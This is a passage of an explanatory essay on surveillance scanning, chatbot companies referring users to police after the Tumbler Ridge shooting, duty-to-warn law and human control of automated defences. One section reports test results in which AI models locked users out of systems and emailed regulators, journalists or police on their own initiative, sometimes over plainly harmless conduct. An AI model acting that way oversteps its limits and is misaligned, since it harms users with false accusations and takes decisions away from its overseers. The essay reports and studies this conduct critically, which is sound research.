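The guarantee also limits what the method can do for protection. The method can reveal that an infection is spreading in a district or that a new type of fraud is becoming common, but it cannot pick out the one person sending threats, because it prevents the result from depending much on any one person.

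Structured transparency, the approach Drexler relies on for verifying weapons, combines such tools. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and others set out its elements in a 2020 paper. Encrypted computation can let a program search data that its operator cannot read. Other techniques limit what the operator can infer from the answer, and let outsiders verify that the data and the calculation are genuine. A police force could learn whether a wanted man had boarded a flight without receiving the names of the other passengers. Their framework also covers who may change these rules, a decision that cryptography can enforce but not make.

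None of these designs corrects a wrong match or makes a bad purpose acceptable. They are weakest when an operator changes what the system searches for. A program that compares pictures with a list of abuse images works the same way if someone adds a banned cartoon of the president, and the phone's owner cannot tell, because the list contains only codes. Apple promised to include only codes that child protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That would have stopped one government from quietly altering the list, but it would not have stopped a government from legally requiring Apple to use a different one.

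The lawful purposes of surveillance also change. EU negotiators are debating whether to permanently extend scanning for known child sexual abuse images to new images and conversations. In the United States, a court opinion released in 2023 said FBI staff had searched Section 702 data, which the government collects to learn about foreigners, for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Someone at the FBI had also searched it for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The NSA did not need to collect anything new for these searches, and encrypting the database against outsiders would not have prevented them.

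An operator can at least make changes to its list of search terms visible by requiring several bodies to approve each new term and by publishing a tamper-proof log of every change. The log has to hide the terms themselves, or criminals would learn what to avoid. Users might therefore see that the list had grown by 5,000 entries overnight but not know what the new entries were.

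## Reporting dangerous users to the police

Companies that run chatbots also scan conversations for danger. Encryption that protects messages between users does not prevent this, because chatbot users are writing to the company's own system. A man who tells a chatbot that he plans to kill his wife may have told nobody else. If software flags the conversation, the company's employees must decide whether to tell the police.

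### From automatic flag to police referral

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, describes a process that becomes more intrusive at each step:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, blocklists, models that reason about a conversation, and software that compares files with codes of known material.
2. Trained employees read the flagged conversations, along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour.
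3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account, along with any others the user holds, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.
4. If a case suggests serious harm outside the conversation, investigators assess it against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

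OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. In 2025 it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It now says it does notify the police, and accepts that a dangerous user might never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

Both versions concern harm to other people. In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring users who threatened only to harm themselves to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. ChatGPT directs them to helplines instead, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress. The non-profit Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that these alerts often came late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

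Stricter rules apply when the police request a user's conversations than when the company volunteers them. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of a user's conversations, unless someone is in danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI refers a user on its own initiative, no judge examines the evidence first. American law allows this if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative between July and September, so these now seem to outnumber governments' requests for content.

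### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

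Ten days later the press reported that OpenAI had banned one of her accounts the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system had detected the account, and employees had reviewed it for rule violations and possible referral to the police. They banned it but, in O'Leary's words, "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

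Accounts of the June decision differ. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on a later Journal report, adds that the user had described gun violence over several days, and that some employees took this as a sign of real violence and wanted to call the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders refused (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No court has ruled on these claims. Weichel's (2026) *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* reports that OpenAI has given the conversations to the federal police but has refused to show them to the province.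 The public therefore cannot judge how clear the warning was.

OpenAI was also slow to come forward. According to the provincial government, company representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack and did not mention the account. The next day, they asked for a contact in the federal police (SeekYourSounds).

The Journal's reporting suggests that the dispute went beyond a single case. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, employees went through about ten cases to settle the criteria for referring users to the police. The investigations team wanted to make far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. In one case, OpenAI had reported a Tennessee pupil who seemed to be planning a school shooting. In another, a Texas teenager had spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school with ChatGPT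 and had uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

The Texas teenager's conversations sound at least as alarming as the published descriptions of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's. Reviewers who want to catch every attacker would therefore have to report many people like the teenager. Some of them will be dangerous, but nobody can tell which ones from the text alone.

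### What changed after the attack

Federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February, and Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said he was disappointed with the meeting (Global News). In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, referrals to local support for users in distress, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

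She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June. The company did not tell journalists when the criteria changed (Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working on the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, so they may have been in force before February. If they were, checking recently banned accounts against them could have led to a report in time.

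OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and wanted a national threshold for reporting. The federal government's Bill C-34, introduced in June, does not set one. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, require protocols for users who talk about suicide or violence, and set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules (Karadeglija and Lee's *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (2026)). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said a duty to inform the police was a different step. OpenAI already had a protocol for reporting, he said, and had "just made an egregious human error" (Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026)).

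OpenAI's explanation does not support him. The company has said that the case fell below its threshold, and it later changed the criteria. This suggests that the rule was flawed, and no law prevents OpenAI or its competitors from repeating the mistake. The bill had not become law by 1 December, when Miller said he was open to reasonable amendments (HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026)).

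Victims' families and survivors have brought 37 claims against OpenAI (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The province also sued the company in California in September, accusing it of negligence, selling a defective product and aiding and abetting the shooting. The province is seeking changes to ChatGPT and the cost of a new school (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

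In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the accounts of people who keep starting them. It also disclosed the 200 referrals. If that figure and the Journal's 15 to 30 a year measure the same thing, the rate has risen more than 25-fold. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not published how many led to an arrest or how many concerned harmless people.

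### What therapists must do

American courts faced a similar question about therapists half a century ago. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar but released him when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action. No one warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

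In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person when they determine, or should have determined by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. In 1985, California's legislature narrowed therapists' liability to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

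The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, since American law does not usually require people to warn others about a stranger. To apply it to a chatbot company, a court would first have to find a comparable relationship. OpenAI's reviewers also have only text, possibly from someone writing a novel, whereas a therapist has met the patient. But if British Columbia's allegation is true, the reviewers had already determined that the user was dangerous, which makes the case much closer to *Tarasoff*. The narrower 1985 rule would offer less support for such a duty, because someone who describes shooting pupils without naming a school may have threatened no identifiable person.

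Tarasoff's death also shows the limits of calling the police, because the psychologist did call them. If someone had warned her, she could have avoided Poddar and might have survived. OpenAI's published policy provides for contacting the police and, in some cases, parents, but it does not mention warning the person a user threatens.

### Should companies have a duty to report?

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that a company may be the only one who knows about a threat. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms (bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, "Potential killer exposed himself in conversations with ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend"). A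 legal duty would also apply to every company, including those that would rather not pay for reviewers.

One objection to reporting is that people who fear it will not seek help. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark argued that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that violence would increase as a result. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Many other things affect homicide rates, so the estimate is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

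Many people who confide in chatbots are vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Leaving self-harm out of the policy on police referrals makes these users less likely to stop confiding in the chatbot, but a frightened user may not know which conversations the company would report. Some might switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody looks for warning signs.

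Another objection is that the police will visit harmless people. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will attack, *q* the chance that a report would prevent the attack, *B* the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of a needless police visit. A report does more good than harm if

*pqB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and the police would stop half the attackers whom companies report. Then it is worth reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of attacking. But at that threshold the police would visit about 500 harmless people for every real attacker, and half the reported attackers would still succeed. The calculation leaves out the people who would stop confiding in AI systems, and the police time that could have gone to stronger leads.

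The value of *C* is disputed. OpenAI worries that a young person and their family suffer distress when officers arrive unannounced. A case in Brazil shows that the harm can be much greater. Rijo describes the arrest of a farmer whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, which might matter a great deal to a court.

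The objection that reporting turns a private company into a police informant concerns all users, including those who are never reported. The police could not lawfully read hundreds of millions of private conversations in the hope of finding a threat, but a company can read them and pass on what it finds. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, points out that the drafters of an earlier Canadian bill deliberately excluded private messages and any general duty to search for harmful content. He thinks that requiring chatbot companies to identify dangerous users would undo those safeguards.

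Geist's argument is strongest against a duty to search. A company that already searches could have a duty to report only what its reviewers find. American companies have this kind of duty for child abuse images, which they must report if they discover them but do not have to look for. However, a company could escape the duty by looking less. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent this would have to require some monitoring, and Geist's objection would then apply again.

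Companies can also do more without involving the police. A woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco says that she warned it in November 2025 about a former partner who was using ChatGPT to harass her. According to her lawsuit, the company had already suspended his account after its software flagged conversations about mass-casualty weapons, then restored it after a human review. By January he was in custody on charges that included bomb threats (IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*). If her allegations are true, OpenAI had a warning from the victim herself, and closing the account would have had little downside.

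Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rejects both a rule to report every disturbing conversation and a private threshold that no outsider can examine. A narrow duty between these two would require a company to report a user once its own reviewers conclude that the user poses a credible threat to others, under a published standard that applies to all companies. This duty would probably have covered Tumbler Ridge if the complaint is accurate, and it would not require any company to read more than it does now. Companies might discourage reviewers from writing down such conclusions to avoid having to report, so someone independent would need to inspect closed cases.

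### AI models that contact the authorities

In OpenAI's process, a person decides whether to call the police, but some AI models have contacted the authorities in tests without anyone telling them to. Anthropic reported this behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Testers gave the model access to a command line, showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructed it to take initiative or act boldly. It frequently locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it worked for an invented drug company, found records of falsified clinical trials and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

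Anthropic did not publish a rate. It said earlier models had done the same thing less readily and warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

The software developer Theo Browne soon built SnitchBench, a public test based on a similar story about a medical company. He varied how boldly the instructions told the model to act and which tools it had, then counted how often it contacted the government or the press. Under the boldest instructions, some models wrote to the government in nearly every run, while others almost never did.

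In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao, Guido Bergman and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary work in a range of realistic, staged cases of misconduct to find out what leads them to report it. Reporting rates again differed widely between model families. A prompt to act morally raised them substantially. Harder tasks, extra tools and a detailed workflow that gave the model something else to do lowered them, so whether a company gets reported might depend on how much other work the model has.

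In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and tests another. In these tests, some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than they were weighing the harm.

These scenarios show that whether a model contacts the police varies with wording unrelated to anyone's guilt. They do not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use, because all of them were artificial and testers had often encouraged the models to act.

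Anthropic now instructs Claude not to report dangerous users to the police. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct without permission could be right in principle, once other options have failed. But it wants Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no procedures for handling such reports.

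There is a case for allowing exceptions to the rule that a person must approve each report. If everyone who could approve a report belongs to the criminal group, the rule protects them. Sometimes there is also no time to ask. Some phones call the emergency services after detecting a severe car crash if the owner does not respond within seconds. Few people object to this, even though skiers who fall over have set off false calls. The owner can cancel the call, the phone responds to a specific kind of event, and nobody is accused of anything.

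For now, an AI system should not accuse a person without a human decision. The model usually sees only the documents that someone has given it, and cannot call a colleague or check whether a file is genuine. A person who wanted to harm a rival could give it forged records so that it reports the rival to the police. One model may also serve millions of users, so a small tendency to misread evidence could produce thousands of false reports. The system can instead refuse to help, tell the user why, and pass its concern to a named person outside the user's chain of command. That last option also covers some cases in which a manager is the wrongdoer.

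### Learning about users without identifying them

AI companies also monitor use without singling anyone out. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced a system called Clio that does this. Claude first extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that many people want help with job applications without seeing anyone's application.

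Clio found that more than 10 per cent of a million conversations were about web and mobile app development. It identified the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy when tested on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

Clio also helped with safety by revealing a network of accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search results. The conversations looked harmless individually but not as a group, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To do this, it had to trace the group back to particular users, so the anonymity lasts only as long as the operator chooses to keep it. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had sometimes flagged job seekers' CVs and questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such mistakes could spare some users from having their conversations read by a person, or even from a police visit.

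OpenAI's estimate of the number of suicidal conversations also names nobody. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a system called Urania, which replaces Clio's rules of thumb for protecting privacy with differential privacy. This gives a stronger guarantee but makes the descriptions less detailed.

Neither Clio nor Urania can identify a lone attacker, but such systems could inform the debate about referrals. Rijo points out that OpenAI published no number of users or conversations to compare with its 200 referrals. Aggregate counts could show how many conversations mention violence, how many the classifiers flag and how many of those reviewers dismiss, without revealing what any user wrote.

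## Which decisions must stay with people

Which decisions should stay with people depends partly on how much time there is, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the person checking the machine is able to check it. An OpenAI employee who reads a flagged conversation can spend hours on it and ask a colleague for advice. The crew of a warship may have less than 90 seconds to respond to a missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second.

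### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if a system cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the system acts without approval while the person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene in time, people are out of the loop. A bank's fraud detector might hold a payment until an employee decides, which puts the employee in the loop. It might instead block the payment and let the employee release it, which puts the employee on the loop. Sailors who set a Phalanx gun to fire automatically are on the loop because they can still switch it off.

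These terms describe a person's place in the process and can mislead readers about what that person can do. If a gun fires two seconds after it detects a target, the sailor beside the switch has almost no influence over that shot. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly criticizes armies that simply put an operator "in the kill chain". The operator often has little time and an incomplete picture, and people tend to accept an automated system's recommendations.

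The campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over weapons, and the phrase spread quickly among diplomats, although nobody had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) took a definition from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs help does not meet the first requirement, because even a strong reason to go out does not move him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

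The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, and to do so even if circumstances were different. Suppose a commander does not want to hit a building with children inside. If the drone's software reports no children only because it cannot recognise them, the report may be true, but it does not track the facts, because the software would report the same thing about a classroom full of pupils. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

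The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it and who properly understood what it could do. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, an officer who switches on an automatic gun is responsible for checking beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do, and its designers are responsible for making that check possible. Without such a person, the machine might cause harm for which nobody seems fairly to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

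Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A system can follow the reasons of legislators or engineers instead of its operator's. Some legal scholars disagree and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning beforehand is enough. A dictator's program for finding dissidents could satisfy both conditions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful control does not make a system good.

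"Meaningful human control" remains vague despite this definition. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of healthcare research, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although writers often mentioned tracing and tracking. Tracking is also very hard to achieve when the relevant facts are subtle. A camera can detect a rifle, but it is much harder to determine whether the man holding it is trying to surrender, and no manufacturer has publicly shown that its software can do this reliably. A missile's speed and course are easier to measure, so automatic missile defence comes closer to meeting the tracking condition than an automatic gun that fires at people.

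### The argument from speed

The usual case for taking people out of the loop is that a defence that waits for approval will fail against the fastest attacks.

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft come too close. On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, the system instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The crew of a cargo plane also descended, following their own system's instruction, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots now defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies, although they may override it in some circumstances.

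Pilots can safely defer to a collision-avoidance system because it does one narrow task, both aircraft carry compatible equipment, and a needless climb does little harm. Armies and network defenders rarely have all these advantages.

Speed also matters only for part of a defence. Before a battery fires, someone has decided where to put it, which areas it covers, what kinds of object it may engage and when to switch it on. Those decisions take hours or weeks, so the speed of a missile is no reason to hand them to a machine. Defenders can often give themselves more time to respond, too. If an intruder can move through a hospital's whole network in three minutes, the hospital may need software that acts in seconds. But it could also divide the network into sections, as fire doors divide a building, which would slow the intruder and give an analyst an hour to decide what to do.

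### When a system may act without approval

A simple rule helps to identify the cases in which speed justifies acting alone. Suppose a system has raised an alarm that a person could check, but only after a delay. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss averted by acting at once instead of after the check, and *C* the cost of acting wrongly. The system should act without approval only if

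*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Put another way, *p* must be greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*). This is like the calculation for reporting dangerous users to the police, except that *L* includes only the harm that waiting would cause. If a thief needs a week to use stolen data and the analyst arrives in ten minutes, *L* is small, even if the data is valuable.

Blocking a connection is usually reversible. Suppose an employee's laptop starts sending large files to an unfamiliar server at night, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate. If this is theft, the files lost in that time are worth £50,000. If it is a backup, blocking it costs £100 before the analyst restores the connection. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 100/50,100, or about 0.2 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 400 (0.25 per cent), the software should block the connection, even though it will be wrong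 nearly every time.

If the connection instead carries readings from intensive care monitors to the nurses, and a wrong block would do £1 million of harm on average before anyone reversed it, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. The software performs the same action in both cases, so an operator cannot simply list "blocking" as safe to automate. Whether it is safe depends on the harm done before someone undoes the action.

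An interceptor strike is irreversible. Suppose a battery protects a camp where a missile would kill 50 people. If the object on the radar could be either a missile or a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing reduces expected deaths when the probability that it is a missile is above 2/52, or about 4 per cent. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 200 people, that probability must be above 200/250, or 80 per cent.

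*p* depends on how common missiles are, as well as on the accuracy of the radar software. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a missile, and the software recognises 99 per cent of missiles but mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for missiles. By the formula used earlier for message scanners, the chance that an alarm is correct is only about 9 per cent. Under the rule, the battery could fire if the only other possibility were a friendly jet, but not if airliners were nearby. Automatic firing is therefore much easier to justify on a warship in an empty sea, where few innocent aircraft fly low and fast towards the ship, than beside an international airport.

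The rule takes *p* as given, but attackers can change it. If they know that a hospital's software cuts connections on slight suspicion, they can make harmless traffic look suspicious so that the software shuts the hospital down.

It also treats each decision separately, although one fault can affect thousands of decisions at once, and a harm that is small for one computer can be large in total. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's defensive software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

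In a conflict, the other side also responds. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that the speed and unpredictability of military AI could create new paths to escalation. They describe simulations by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. These were general-purpose models in an invented world, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often a real defence system would escalate. But *C* for a wrong shot at a border should include the chance that it starts a war, though nobody knows how to estimate that chance well.

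People sometimes have relevant information that a system's sensors do not measure. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The case shows what a human check can add, though one lucky judgement does not prove that people are better than machines at assessing such warnings.

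The rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, whereas the laws of war forbid soldiers to attack civilians deliberately, even to save more lives. It also takes no account of consent, so it would let a bank block payments for its customers' own good, which is the kind of paternalism Mill opposed. Finally, it compares only acting with waiting, although a milder action, such as slowing a suspicious connection, might be better than either.

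Some people would reject any such calculation when a human life is at stake. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, holds that no machine should ever decide whether a person lives or dies, because machines cannot understand the value of life and nobody can hold an object accountable (Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*). Critics reply that a tired soldier's mistake does the victim the same harm, and that a ban could lead to more deaths if machines made fewer mistakes. This reply depends on evidence that machines make fewer mistakes in the places where armies would use them. Türk's objection is weakest against systems that shoot at missiles, which have nobody on board, though the Patriot, a system built for missiles, has killed people.

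### When the human check fails

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. They fired and killed both men on board the jet.

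On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the software misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody had ordered the crew to fire. An officer told them to bring the launchers to "ready", but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill somebody. The board blamed the system's largely automatic operation and training that encouraged crews to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

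More human control does not always help. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

The Patriot crews' trust in the software is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the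 time, even though it was contradicted by other instruments that they had been told were completely reliable.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group assessed about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

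Both experiments included more wrong advice than a good system would give, so they don't show how often people are misled in ordinary work. The effect also did not appear in Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's (2023) experiments in the Netherlands, where people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one of their studies, however, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, so a human check could do more harm than good for members of a disliked minority.

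A poor check also changes the decision rule. If the reviewer wrongly approves a share *a* of false alarms, waiting no longer avoids *C* in those cases, so the right-hand side of the rule becomes (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *C*. If reviewers approved 65 per cent of false alarms in the airliner example, the threshold for firing automatically would fall from 80 per cent to about 58 per cent. If they approved every alarm, it would fall to zero, because the reviewers would add only delay. A manufacturer could use this to argue for removing the reviewers, but a battery that has no working check and often mistakes airliners for missiles should not be switched on near an airport. The rule doesn't cover that decision, because it assumes the system is already running.

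In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some forbid "solely" automated decisions, while others require officials to keep the final say or have meaningful input. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the official who failed to correct it. An agency can also avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone routinely approve what the algorithm decides.

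Green's evidence came mostly from areas such as courts and public services, where decisions are slower than in air defence, so time pressure alone cannot explain his findings. But he does not show that oversight can never work, and some of the remedies below rest on evidence that it can be improved.

A check may also get worse over time because the people who perform it lose practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had started using AI in some bowel examinations to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer,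 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The study was not a randomised trial, and other changes may explain part of the fall. The centres performed about three-quarters more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate was only 25.3 per cent even with AI, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed as well. Still, defensive systems could carry a similar risk. An operator may keep analysts in case the software fails, but they may have lost the ability to work without it by the time it does.

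### Making the check work

One set of remedies concerns the design of the system. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the presence of a person somewhere in the chain does not preserve human authority. They propose four properties for military AI:

- Contestability: authorised staff can reject or override the system's output without disrupting their work.
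- Traceability: staff can see which model, data and rules shaped the output.
- Escalation structure: ambiguous or very serious cases go automatically to more senior reviewers.
- Non-self-execution: the output of a model cannot directly trigger the use of force, coercion or any other action with strategic consequences.

Wei and Shu mainly want to stop commercial suppliers from controlling a state's military decisions, the subject of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments. The Patriot cases are a useful test of the four properties.

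Traceability might have saved the Tornado if the crew that fired on it had seen that the software was using very broad criteria to recognise missiles. Non-self-execution would have stopped the launch that killed White, but it would also rule out the automatic firing that a ship needs against a missile seconds away. It is therefore better suited to systems that advise commanders than to last-ditch defences. Escalation takes time and a working connection to headquarters. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already reject the software's classification, so contestability would not have helped without a change in their training.

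Other remedies are meant to make reviewers think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs such as asking people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the recommendation did, but people tended to dislike the ones that helped them most. An operator who asks staff which design they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one.

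Airport software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and gives the airport a record of how many threats each one misses. A company could do the same with its fraud or security alarms. This would also give the company an estimate of *a*, which most operators currently have to guess.

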